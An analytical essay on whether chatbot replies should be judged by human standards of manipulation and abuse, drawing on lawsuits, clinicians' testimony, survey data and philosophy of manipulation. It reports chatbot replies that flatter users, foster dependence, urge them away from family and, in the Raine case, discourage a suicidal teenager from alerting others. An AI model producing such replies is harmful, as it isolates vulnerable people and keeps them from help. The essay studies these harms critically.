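# Should AI chatbots be judged by human standards of manipulation and abuse?

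## What the comparison with a human speaker asks

People have used chatbots in large numbers since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, mostly for information and work, but some also talk to them about loneliness, quarrels and love. Some of the replies would alarm a reader who thought a person had written them. The psychiatrist John Torous, for example, has said that he would call certain chatbot lines abusive and manipulative if they came from a person. In this human comparison, we consider how people would judge a chatbot's words if a person had said them in the same setting. The comparison involves several questions, which an invented example helps to separate.

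### One message from a flatmate, a therapist and a chatbot

Suppose Ruth has fallen out with two friends and writes to a chatbot about it late at night. The chatbot replies, "Your friends see only part of you. I see all of it."

If the sender is Ruth's flatmate, the message makes one claim that is true of everybody's friends and another that is true of nobody. Together they give her a bad reason to turn to him and away from her friends. A single text like this may still be clumsy comfort, but it looks much worse if he sends a version every time she plans an evening out.

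The same words are worse coming from her therapist, even if the therapist sends them only once and means them kindly. A therapist has taken on duties that a flatmate has not, including keeping the relationship within limits and helping the client rely on people outside therapy.

If a companion chatbot sent the message, the message is false in another way, because the system has only the text Ruth has typed and whatever the product has stored about her. It is also hard to identify anyone who meant it.

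Three questions apply to each of these messages: is sending it a wrongful kind of act, is the speaker to blame, and who must answer for it by apologising, paying or putting things right? In everyday life the answers sometimes differ. If a fourteen-year-old copies Ruth's message from a film to console a classmate, we would discourage it, but hardly anyone would blame her. A dog's owner may have to answer for a bite although nobody blames the dog. The questions seldom need separating in the flatmate's case, because the same man sent the message, is to blame and must answer for it. They do need separating for the chatbot, because its words may be of a wrongful kind while the blame falls on nobody, or on people who never saw the message, and a company may have to answer for it either way.

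The demand that chatbots meet "the same standard" as people is ambiguous in a similar way. It can mean the same conduct standard, which is a rule about what someone may say or do, whatever their state of mind. A speed limit is one example. A rule against telling a lonely person that only you understand them would apply to a flatmate, a therapist and a chatbot, regardless of motive.

Judging chatbots by human standards can also mean applying the same test of blameworthiness, which normally depends on what the speaker intended, knew or should have known. Anyone who wants chatbots treated strictly should be wary of this test, because if a language model has no intentions, it will never be found blameworthy.

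Judging chatbots by human standards can also mean holding them to the duties of a human role. This requires specifying the role, since a message that breaches a therapist's duties may breach none of a flatmate's. Much of the disagreement about chatbots mixes these senses. For example, a critic may say that a therapist would lose her licence for such a message, and a defender may reply that the program has no intentions. Both can be right, because the critic is talking about role duties and the defender is talking about culpability.

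### The words people use for it

Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually think wrong, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has run out of reasons to give her. He might make her feel guilty, or let her see that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship. The entry separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong, so someone who shows that Ruth's message is manipulative still has to argue that sending it was wrong. The answers can affect each other, however. If Tonya is planning something seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulation at all.

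Gaslighting, also among Irving's options, means leading someone to distrust their own memory, perception or judgement. A husband does it when he insists that a quarrel his wife remembers never took place, until she trusts his memory over her own. Love-bombing is intense early affection and praise that makes the recipient dependent on the giver. Within a week, a new boyfriend might be sending flowers to his girlfriend's office every day and telling her that nobody has ever understood him so well, until she feels unable to refuse him anything.

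Psychological abuse is a pattern of non-physical conduct that harms, demeans or controls another person, as when a father ridicules his son at dinner most evenings. Coercive control is a sustained pattern of isolating, monitoring, demeaning or threatening a partner or relative that takes away their independence. A man exercises it when he reads his wife's messages, keeps her bank card and decides which friends she may see. Lawyers and clinicians use narrower definitions, but both terms require a pattern. Ruth's message could be manipulative on its own, but one would need to read the rest of the conversation before calling it abuse.

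Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tends to agree with and flatter the user even where this is inaccurate or against the user's interests. The human counterpart is the friend who praises a hopeless business plan. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gives the example of a reply which agrees that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them, when the model has only one side of the story. A sycophant goes along with the direction the user has already taken, whereas a manipulator normally pulls the other person towards something the manipulator wants. The reply Ruth received could be sycophantic if she had just written that the chatbot knew her better than anyone, but it looks more like manipulation if she had written that she was on her way to make peace with her friends, because it then pulls against what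 she wanted to do.

### How a chatbot produces such a message

The program behind a chatbot is a language model. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a function that takes a string of words and returns a probability for every word that could come next. Strictly, it works with tokens, chunks of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, until the reply is complete. After "Your friends see only part of you. I see", the words "all", "more" and "you" each have some probability, so Ruth might have received a different sentence on another run.

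The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Human writing contains many claims that one person is the only one who understands another, and a model that can predict such sentences can also produce them.

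In post-training, developers adjust the weights again to make "good" replies more likely. They may supply ideal answers to imitate, or use a second model to grade replies. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score sample replies and the developer tunes the model towards the high-scoring ones. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, trace sycophancy to this step. Raters, like everyone else, prefer information that fits their beliefs and conclusions that comfort them. A validating reply gets a "thumbs up" immediately, but any harm it does comes later, when nobody is rating. Dohnány and colleagues call this proxy failure, because training improves the rating, which is only a stand-in for the person's wellbeing.

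Training on feedback from a product's own users can reward replies that users rate highly or replies that keep them talking. These signals differ, since a person can rate an answer highly and then log off. Either can make the model more likely to produce the message, even if no one at the company wants Ruth to drop her friends.

Developers can, however, look for such habits and train against them. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and found sycophancy in 9% of them overall and in 25% of those about relationships. The company then wrote artificial relationship scenarios based on the situations that had gone wrong, had the model produce two answers to each, and had a separate copy of the model grade them against the company's written principles. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its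 predecessor when giving relationship guidance. Anthropic concedes that it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data, because too much else changed between the two models. Still, a company that can measure a habit of speech would struggle to claim that it could not have known about it.

After training, the model has one set of weights, but its replies can vary widely because it works from all the text it receives. That text starts with the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company sends with every query. The company can use it to create a persona, such as a devoted boyfriend called Leo. If the product has a memory, it may also insert notes from earlier conversations. The current conversation follows, including any instructions from the user, and ends with Ruth's latest message. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 28% of surveyed Americans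 who use chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes had given their bot instructions on how to treat them, and 16% had customised its personality.

The user's messages matter even without such instructions. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of guidance conversations in which the user pushed back against Claude's answer, compared with 9% of those without pushback. Models also tend to stay consistent with what a conversation already contains, which Anthropic compares to a moving ship that is hard to turn. The two hundred messages before Ruth's may have influenced it a good deal. But Dohnány and colleagues point out that a user who dislikes a chatbot's persona can give it new instructions or start a fresh conversation, which nobody can do with a flatmate.

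The same two sentences can have different origins. The company may have written a persona that clings to the user. Ruth may have asked for a jealous lover in a role-play, in which case the message is closer to a line in a play she commissioned. Or neither of them may have asked for it, and the message is a by-product of training. Who should answer for the message depends on which of these happened, and in the role-play case it is doubtful that anything wrongful happened.

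### General assistants, companion chatbots and their users

The human role that a chatbot most resembles depends partly on the product. General assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are for any task a user can put into words. Makers of companion chatbots design or market them as friends, partners or confidants. Dohnány and colleagues name Replika and Character.AI as products explicitly meant to substitute for human company. Anthropic says it did not design Claude for emotional support.

 

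In practice, people do not keep to these categories. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) quotes Anthropic's finding that long coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turn into companionship. In the Elon survey, 83% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past six months and only 8% had used Character.AI, although these figures cover use for any purpose.

In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) argue that the risk exists with both kinds of product. The user confides in a system that responds with simulated empathy but has nothing at stake and is accountable to nobody. They conclude that people should treat chatbots primarily as tools. Their paper synthesizes earlier research and includes hypotheses that they say still need testing. If they are right about the asymmetry, the word "friend" is a poor guide to the duties that should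 apply, even when a chatbot is advertised as one.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots this way vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In the same survey, one in ten adults said they use them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, 20% use them for emotional support and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

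Elon University's figure is much higher, at 27% of adult internet users, but it counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including amusing themselves. Only 20% of that group had turned to a chatbot when lonely, or about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship.

British figures show the same spread. In a UK survey of 2,028 people, reported in the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 54% of UK adults use AI tools and that 12% of those users, or roughly 6% of all adults, do so for "conversational purposes", which need not involve companionship.

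Counting messages instead of people makes the practice look even rarer. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, classified a sample of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025, excluding users who said they were under 18. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for 0.4%. But 1.9% of the roughly 2.6 billion messages ChatGPT was handling each day by June 2025 is about 50 million a day.

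None of these figures shows how often a chatbot produces anything like Ruth's message, though the Elon survey comes closest. Among respondents who use chatbots for personal purposes, 35% said their bot sometimes agrees with them too much, 27% said it sometimes wants to keep them talking, and 6% said it sometimes discourages them from talking with other people. These are users' own impressions, and someone who has come to believe that only the chatbot understands her may not describe its replies as discouragement.

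## What clinicians say, and the cases they speak about

A real lawsuit quotes a message similar to the invented one to Ruth. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death by suicide of their sixteen-year-old son, Adam, and their complaint quotes from his conversations with ChatGPT. In one exchange about his brother, ChatGPT replied that the brother might love him but had "only met the version of you you let him see". It added that it had seen all of it and was still his friend.

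The news site TechCrunch quoted this message in a November 2025 article about several such lawsuits. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard teaching hospital, told the site that if a person were saying these things, he would assume they were being "abusive and manipulative". He added that you would say this person was taking advantage of someone in a weak moment. He also said it was hard to understand why such conversations happen and to what extent.

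This is the clearest statement of the human comparison from a clinician, but Torous was describing only what he would assume about a person. A psychiatrist who hears that a patient's boyfriend talks like this will infer more than he has been told, for instance that the boyfriend wants something from her and will probably do it again. Torous did not claim that the same inferences hold for ChatGPT.

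Torous was more cautious before Congress that same week. His *Written Statement of John Torous MD MBI* (2025) used neither "abusive" nor "manipulative". He called the risks real but poorly understood, acknowledged that millions of Americans find some support in these products, and said that research into the harms is limited without data from the companies. He also described interviewing a man on a locked psychiatric ward who thought his chatbot "was trying to be supportive" when it assured him that he was doing very well. This reassurance was sycophantic, but if a well-meaning aunt had told him the same thing, we would think her badly informed, not abusive. Judging chatbots by human standards can therefore lead to mild verdicts as well as harsh ones.

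### The exchanges in the complaints

Clinicians' harsh judgments rest mostly on messages that plaintiffs' lawyers have published. Futurism reported that families in the United States and Canada filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025. Four concern people who died by suicide, and three concern people who survived a mental health crisis. TechCrunch found that in at least three of the seven cases, ChatGPT had explicitly encouraged the user to cut off people close to them. The accounts below are the plaintiffs' allegations, and their lawyers chose which messages to quote.

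Some of the messages encourage the user to keep away from family. Zane Shamblin, 23, had avoided calling his mother on her birthday. ChatGPT replied that he didn't owe anyone his presence just because it was a birthday, and that feeling "real" mattered more than a forced text. A friend might say this to someone whose mother had treated him cruelly, but according to TechCrunch, Shamblin had told ChatGPT nothing to suggest that he got on badly with his family, so the reason for keeping his distance came from ChatGPT.

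Hannah Madden, who was 32, first used ChatGPT for work and later asked it about spirituality. Her lawyers allege that it eventually described her friends and relatives as "spirit-constructed energies" she could ignore, and offered to lead her through a "cord-cutting ritual" to release her from her parents. Madden survived after involuntary psychiatric care. Matthew Raine made a similar allegation about his son, telling a Senate subcommittee that ChatGPT had been "actively encouraging him to isolate himself from friends and family", according to testimony quoted by WKBW.

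In other messages, ChatGPT claimed a special understanding of the user. The best known is the one about Adam's brother. After his first suicide attempt, Adam wrote that he had tried, without words, to get his mother to notice an injury, and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT's response included "I saw it. I see you." ChatGPT told Joseph Ceccanti, who was 48 and had developed religious delusions, that they were talking like real friends "because that's exactly what we are".

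Many lines of this sort are harmless on their own. Madden's lawyers counted more than 300 times in about two months that ChatGPT told her "I'm here", a phrase most people have used to comfort somebody. Austin Gordon's case, described by 404 Media, is harder to judge. Gordon wrote that he wanted to get back together with his former girlfriend. ChatGPT agreed with him that this was a bad idea for now, told him he was not a bad person for wishing otherwise, and added, "Keep coming back here when you need." The advice is sensible and the tone is kind. But one would expect the invitation to return both from a good friend and from a product whose maker benefits when people return, and a reader cannot tell which it is from that sentence alone.

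The most serious allegations are that ChatGPT discouraged people from getting help. Ceccanti asked it in April 2025 about seeing a therapist. According to the complaint, ChatGPT gave him no help finding one and presented further conversation with itself as the better option. He died four months later. ChatGPT repeatedly suggested that Adam Raine tell someone how he felt, but the Oman Observer reports "key moments when it deterred him from seeking help". When he sent a photograph of his injury and asked whether people would notice it, the reply included advice on hiding it. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT told him not to leave it and said their conversation should be the first place where someone actually saw him.

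That last message combines all three patterns, and a reader doesn't need clinical training to see what is wrong with it. A boy had described a way to get his family to step in, and the reply steered him back to the chat.

OpenAI has responded to the factual claims as well as the legal ones. It told TechCrunch that the cases were heartbreaking and that it was reviewing the filings. It also said it was working with clinicians to train ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations and direct people to real-world support. Fortune (2025) reports that hours before the Senate hearing in September 2025, the company had promised to try to detect users under 18 and to let parents set hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called such announcements a common tactic just before a damaging hearing.

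In the Raine case, PolitiFact reports, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied responsibility for the harm his parents allege. In its November 2025 court filing, the company argued that the complaint quoted selectively, that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the full chat history showed ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times. It gave the court the transcripts under seal.

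This reply is very relevant to what caused his death, but less relevant to whether particular messages were wrong. Suppose a flatmate tells a suicidal young man a hundred times to see a doctor, and one evening talks him out of letting his mother know. The hundred occasions count in the flatmate's favour and make it unlikely that he planned to isolate anyone, but they don't make his advice that evening acceptable.

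### Codependency, cults and the therapist's licence

Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who directs a mental health innovation lab at Stanford, made a different comparison in the same TechCrunch article. She said that chatbots that are always available and always validate the user are "codependency by design". Codependency is an informal term for a relationship in which two people's need for each other crowds out the rest of their lives. The term fits only partly, because a chatbot doesn't need the user. Vasan's main concern was that someone whose primary confidant is a chatbot has nobody to check their thoughts against reality. She said an AI could create this closed loop "accidentally", whereas people assume a manipulative boyfriend acts on purpose. Yet she also called the behaviour deeply manipulative and attributed the motive to the companies, which want engagement rather than the power a cult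 leader seeks.

The comparison with cults comes mainly from Amanda Montell, a linguist, not a clinician. She studies the language that cults use to recruit and keep members. Montell told TechCrunch that she saw love-bombing in the ChatGPT exchanges, as used by real cult leaders, who want to seem the only answer to a follower's problems. A linguist is well placed to identify the rhetorical devices in these texts but has less authority on how they affected the people who read them. Madden's lawyers had already compared ChatGPT to a cult leader in their complaint.

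The American Psychological Association (APA) bases its argument on the duties of a therapist. Its chief executive, Arthur Evans, spoke to a Federal Trade Commission panel in early 2025 about two teenagers who had consulted "psychologist" characters on Character.AI, a platform where users create and talk to fictional personas. One of the boys died by suicide and the other became violent towards his parents. Evans said the characters had failed to challenge dangerous beliefs and had even encouraged them. He added that a human therapist who gave the same answers could have lost their licence or faced civil or criminal liability, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders*. Character.AI's developer has denied the allegations in the case of the boy who died. Dupré reports in *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI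 Chatbots* that the APA also asked the commission in writing to investigate chatbot makers for deceptive practices.

Evans did not have to call anyone a manipulator, since a therapist can breach her duties even with good motives. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in the journal of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law, likewise argues that licensed professionals in general would probably breach their duty to the patient and risk malpractice suits if they gave the advice that some chatbots have given.

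The difficulty is showing that the duty applies, which is easiest when a chatbot claims to be a psychologist, as the characters in Evans's examples did. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, his Senate testimony as the APA's chief of psychology, Prinstein (2025) points out that most states restrict titles such as "psychologist" and "psychiatrist" but let anyone use "therapist". In the exchanges above, ChatGPT mostly claimed no such title. It called itself a friend, a role that requires no licence.

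Allen Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University who led the fourth edition of the American diagnostic manual, has written the most about harm. In 2025, he and a student published *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* in Psychiatric Times, using the medical term for harm caused by treatment. They searched academic databases and news coverage from November 2024 to July 2025 and sorted what they found under headings such as suicide, self-harm, psychosis, eating disorders and sexual harassment. In one case, a man came to believe that he was living in a simulation and followed a chatbot's instructions to have minimal contact with friends and family.

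Frances and his co-author describe their report as "necessarily anecdotal", and it needs careful reading. It mixes lawsuits, news stories and tests in which researchers posed as patients. It mistakenly describes a criminal case, in which a man entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow intending to kill the Queen, as a test of the companion chatbot Replika. Its list of chatbots includes BetterHelp, a service that connects clients with human therapists. It also says that the chatbot in the simulation case "confessed" to having manipulated the man and twelve others. This confession is weak evidence of manipulation, because a language model that goes along with a user's suggestions will also go along with an accusation, and the chatbot had no evident access to information about the twelve others.

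In a later article with two other psychiatrists, *Medical Morality vs Chatbot Morality* (2025), Frances comes closer to the language of abuse. They write that companies program chatbots "to seduce their users" with constant validation, mirroring and compliments, and they support this claim about intent by pointing to the money that time on screen brings in. His more recent *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), with Noorily, is more balanced. It lists benefits for isolated people, for older people who need help with medication and appointments, and for people with social anxiety or autism who want to practise conversation. Frances and Noorily also ask for stronger protection for children and adolescents, whom they consider particularly vulnerable to emotional manipulation.

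### The argument in steps

None of these clinicians sets out a formal argument, but most of what they say fits into one:

1. Words from a chatbot affect the reader in much the way that the same words from a person would.
2. Words that isolate a distressed person, or keep them from getting help, can therefore do the same kind of harm whichever source they come from.
3. Clinicians recognise manipulation and abuse from what someone says and what it does to the other person, without waiting for proof of motive.
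4. So the warning signs that clinicians use for people apply to chatbots too.

The claim that people experience a chatbot's words as they would a person's has the broadest support. In *Innovation with Integrity*, her testimony at the House hearing where Torous also spoke, the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei (2025) said that relationships with chatbots "can feel real and mutual, even though they are one-way". Vasan similarly described an echo chamber that feels like a genuine relationship, and Frances notes that users soon give their chatbot a name and a gender. A psychiatrist writing on the medical commentary site KevinMD (2026) warns that stress leaves people open to any voice that seems warm, confident and always available.

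The best evidence for this step may be the successful trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by Dartmouth researchers, which the forensic psychiatry editorial describes. Its users became less depressed than people on a waiting list, and they reported a bond with it similar to the one patients report with human therapists. If people can become attached enough to a program to benefit from what it tells them, they can probably be hurt by it too.

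Shamblin knew that ChatGPT was a machine, but this did not keep him from spending time with it. In his suicide note, he grieved that he had spent "more time with artificial intelligence than with people" (Deseret News, 2025). His case counts against the possible objection that users will discount what a chatbot tells them because they know it is a machine. He is only one man, though, and others may find it easier to dismiss what a chatbot says about their brother.

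Evans, Frances and Wei all support the claim that the harm is similar. Wei lists emotional dependence, worsening loneliness and social withdrawal among the risks. Prinstein suggests that chatbots may influence teenagers more than a person would, because emerging research indicates that teenagers trust information from AI more than they trust parents and teachers. For this he cites only a study of adolescents' social media use and a set of recommendations for parents and early childhood educators, so the point needs better evidence.

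The harm a chatbot can do also differs from the harm an abusive partner can do. A controlling husband frightens his wife partly because he can follow her, take her money or hit her. A chatbot can do none of these things, and its user can close the app. But a chatbot can respond attentively at every hour of the night, which no husband can. Chatbots are best placed to do harm through words and constant availability, such as dependence and estrangement, which excludes most of what makes people afraid of a partner.

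Torous and the KevinMD author make the claim about how clinicians recognise abuse. "Psychiatrists spend their lives listening to words," the KevinMD author writes, adding that reassurance can become harm when it validates a dangerous belief. This is true but incomplete. A psychiatrist normally hears about a boyfriend over many sessions and can ask what happened before he made a remark and how he behaved the next day, whereas the published ChatGPT lines are excerpts.

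The warning signs also come from experience with people. A remark like "only I understand you" alarms a clinician partly because men who say it tend to become jealous, make threats and demand money. A chatbot that produces the same remark can't be assumed to follow it with the same behavior. The transcript studies are the relevant evidence on whether one such message predicts others.

The argument still works if its conclusion is modest. A doctor who sees a certain kind of bruise is right to ask about it before she knows whether anybody struck the patient, even if the cause turns out to be a fall. Similarly, a clinician whose patient reports that a chatbot discourages her from seeing her sister has good reason to look further. The argument does not establish that the chatbot is an abuser or that anyone at the company meant the patient harm.

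### Clinicians who qualify the comparison

Several clinicians who take the risks of chatbots seriously describe them in terms other than human manipulation and abuse. Prinstein calls chatbots deceptive and highly influential, but he also writes in a heading that they "do not mimic human relationships", and he refers to the "distinctly unhuman relationships they offer". He objects that they agree too much. Friends argue and misunderstand each other, and teenagers learn empathy and compromise by working through it. Even a manipulative friend would provide some of this conflict. On Prinstein's account, a chatbot might harm a teenager without ever saying anything that would be wrong for a person to say.

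In *AI-induced psychosis* (Basile, 2026), the psychologist Carolina Estevez compares chatbots to a Rorschach inkblot, an ambiguous shape that psychologists once commonly used to draw out a patient's thoughts. She says that what you see in it "says more about you than the shape itself", although a chatbot can pull a vulnerable person deeper into their own narrative. Unlike an inkblot, however, a chatbot responds to each user. Calling it manipulative would be a mistake if all the material came from the user, but the sentence about Adam's brother was in the chatbot's reply. The psychiatrist Ryan Sultan takes a middle position in the same article. He says the technology is not inherently dangerous, and that the danger may lie in its human-like language when the user is prone to delusions or psychosis.

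Dohnány and colleagues make this middle position more precise. They argue that the user's biases and the chatbot's reinforce each other, producing risks "that neither humans nor chatbots would generate alone". People usually think of abuse as something one person does to another, and that idea fits such a loop badly. It fits worst in the delusion cases, where the user usually brings the belief and the chatbot elaborates on it. It fits Shamblin's birthday message better, because the push away from his mother seems to have come from ChatGPT.

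Other clinicians consider the comparison with an abuser irrelevant, because the practical alternative to a chatbot is often nobody. In JMIR's *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, many respondents preferred to ask how AI could work alongside clinicians, and one suggested that its attraction reflects "the inadequacies of the mental health system". The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) also describes a system with too few providers and many people without the insurance to pay for them. Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, does not compare chatbots to anyone either, but he told Columbia Magazine that people should not be relying on them for emotional support or therapy.

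The American Psychological Association's April 2026 survey of 1,242 licensed psychologists, *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, gives some idea of how common these views are. Of those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% said that patients felt supported or validated and 41% that patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. But 36% of psychologists reported patients becoming dependent, and 15% reported patients developing distorted thinking or delusions. Nearly all (97%) agreed that chatbots may "inadvertently" reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs.

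Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited completed the survey, and those with strong opinions or patients who worried them may have been more likely to do so. The percentages count psychologists rather than patients, so one who has seen a single dependent patient counts as much as one who has seen ten. Even so, more of them reported seeing comfort than dependence. The question about reinforcement included the word "inadvertently", so a psychologist could agree without believing that chatbots manipulate anybody.

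### What cases can and cannot establish

If the quoted messages are genuine, the complaints show that such exchanges occur, including one in which a widely used chatbot discouraged a suicidal teenager from alerting his family. OpenAI's reported defence in the Raine case concerns context and cause, not whether the messages were made up. One such message is enough to raise the question of whether it was wrongful, since being rare would not make it acceptable.

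These cases cannot show how rare this behavior is. People whom a chatbot has helped do not sue, and lawyers quote the worst lines they find. At least three of seven complaints describe encouragement to cut off loved ones, but we can't infer from this what proportion of ChatGPT's users receive such encouragement, because the product handles tens of millions of messages about relationships and personal reflection every day. The exchanges also come from 2025 or earlier versions of ChatGPT and may be a poor guide to later models.

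The cases clinicians discuss cannot establish what caused a death or a breakdown. In the complaint, quoted by Fortune (2025), the Raines' lawyers call Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". But people in distress may turn to a chatbot because they are getting worse, in which case the heaviest users will be the most unwell even if the chatbot has no effect on them. Torous cites OpenAI's figure that more than a million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that contain explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning. Some deaths would occur in a group that size even if every reply were exemplary. Wei, who is generally worried about these products, says it remains uncertain whether chatbots cause delusional spirals or contribute to them in people already at risk.

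Doctors do sometimes learn about a cause from a few cases. In 1961 the obstetrician William McBride wrote a short letter to *The Lancet* about malformed babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. A small number of births was strong evidence because those malformations were otherwise extremely rare. Suicide and psychosis are much more common and have many causes, so the same number of cases is much weaker evidence, though still a reason to do the controlled research.

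The unquoted messages could make ChatGPT's conduct look better or worse, since they might include the hundred referrals to help that OpenAI describes, or many more lines like the one about Adam's brother. They would also show what each user had asked for. ChatGPT wrote to Shamblin in lower case and called him "king", as a close friend his own age might have done. It is unclear from the published excerpts whether he had asked for that style, ChatGPT had picked it up from his messages, or an earlier conversation had set the tone.

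## Whether manipulation requires intent

When a patient says her boyfriend claims to be the only one who understands her, a clinician will guess at what he wants. A chatbot that makes the same claim may have no intention at all. Many philosophers hold that influence without intention is not manipulation, however much harm it does. If they are right and the chatbot intended nothing, its message to Ruth was not the same kind of act as the flatmate's, and the human comparison fails before the question of blame arises.

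### Why intention seems to matter

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how intention can make an act wrong. Jones is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that the passengers can't help bumping into each other. He spots a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. If a lurch of the train had pushed the rival out, it would have been bad luck, but Jones wronged him by doing it on purpose.

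The same is true of words. A woman tells her brother over lunch, "Mum hasn't slept properly since you moved out." She may be passing on news he would want, or she may want him to move back and have picked the sentence to make him feel guilty. He hears the same words either way, but he would feel manipulated only if he found out about the plan.

The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that manipulation has a mental element, "a combination of intent and recklessness" (quoted in the Stanford entry). The manipulator aims to get another person to do what she wants and is reckless about how she does it. She need not wish anyone harm or realise that she has this aim. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (Pepp, Sterken and colleagues, 2024) attributes a similar view to most philosophers who work on the subject. On this view, a manipulator intends to get someone to do something and shows too little concern for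 that person as an agent who makes up her own mind.

Kate Manne thinks that people can behave manipulatively without consciously intending to, and even while consciously intending not to. In her example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks pay her too little attention. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, which seems to be the point of giving them, though Joan never consciously intends it. A philosopher who requires a conscious plan can reply that Joan isn't manipulating anyone. But the same requirement would exclude small children, who manipulate their parents long before they can form complicated plans, and some adults who manipulate from habit. We may blame them less, but we still call what they do manipulation.

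Manne's looser account of intent still does not cover chatbots. Joan is unaware of her aim, but she has it because she feels neglected and wants to be noticed, and we can imagine her presents getting bigger as the visits become rarer. If a language model wants nothing, it has no unconscious aims either.

Massimo Renzo's recent work, which the Stanford entry also describes, suggests why the aim might matter so much. He argues that a manipulator exploits his victim's ability to weigh reasons, rather than switching it off, so that her own thinking serves his ends. This fits how people react when they learn they were misled. Someone whose friend lied to her about the train feels used, while someone who relied on a misprinted timetable is annoyed but doesn't feel used, because a thing with no ends of its own cannot use anybody.

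The objection to calling chatbots manipulative then has two premises:

1. Someone manipulates another person only if they aim, consciously or not, to get that person to do, think or feel something.
2. A language model has no aims.

It follows that a chatbot cannot manipulate anyone. Its messages may still do harm, and people may still manipulate users through it, as a fraudster does through a letter. If an employee writes a persona that pleads with users whenever they try to leave, the employee has the intention Baron requires. The objection matters most when the message is an unplanned by-product of training. Those who think such a message can still be manipulation have to reject one of the premises.

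### Definitions that look only at the influence

The simplest way to reject the first premise is to define manipulation by what happens to the person being influenced. Anne Barnhill defines it as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for them, typically in ways that are not in her interest. For example, a belief falls short if it is false, and fear falls short if there is nothing to be afraid of. Allen Wood describes manipulation as influence that bypasses or subverts a person's rational decision-making. He also wants the word to refer to facts that give us reason to condemn something, instead of merely expressing our disapproval.

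Under these definitions, we can easily assess Ruth's case without knowing anything about the company or the model. The message offers her a false belief and a bad reason to turn away from her friends. If it works, she will make a worse decision than if she had thought about the quarrel.

But the definitions also cover things that no one would call manipulation. Pepp and colleagues describe Daniel, who has been sober for three months and has left a relationship built on heavy drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and is suddenly overcome by a desire to get drunk. The stranger's face has influenced Daniel's desires without engaging his reason, and against his interests, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him. In a simpler case, someone mistakes a streak of mud on a wall for a crack. The mud has caused a false belief, but it hasn't manipulated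 anyone.

Ordinary good manners raise the same problem. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, points out that we smile at a clerk to get better service and dress up for a job interview. Both influence people without giving them reasons, and normally neither is manipulative. Cohen's objection targets definitions of manipulation as bypassing reason, so Barnhill can answer it more easily than Wood can, because a smile rarely leaves the clerk worse off.

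These definitions may also miss some cases. Moti Gorin imagines a politician who persuades voters with sound arguments, but only because she has worked out that doing so will win her the election. Her voters reason well and reach a sensible conclusion. Anyone who thinks she is still manipulating them needs a definition that depends on why she chose her words.

### Behaviour that exists because it works

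Pepp and colleagues keep the idea that manipulation bypasses rational decision-making, but to exclude Daniel's case they also require that the behaviour occur partly because it tends to influence people in this way. The stranger's face doesn't meet this condition, since its effect on recovering drinkers doesn't explain why it looks as it does. Nor does the mud, which isn't on the wall because people mistake it for a crack.

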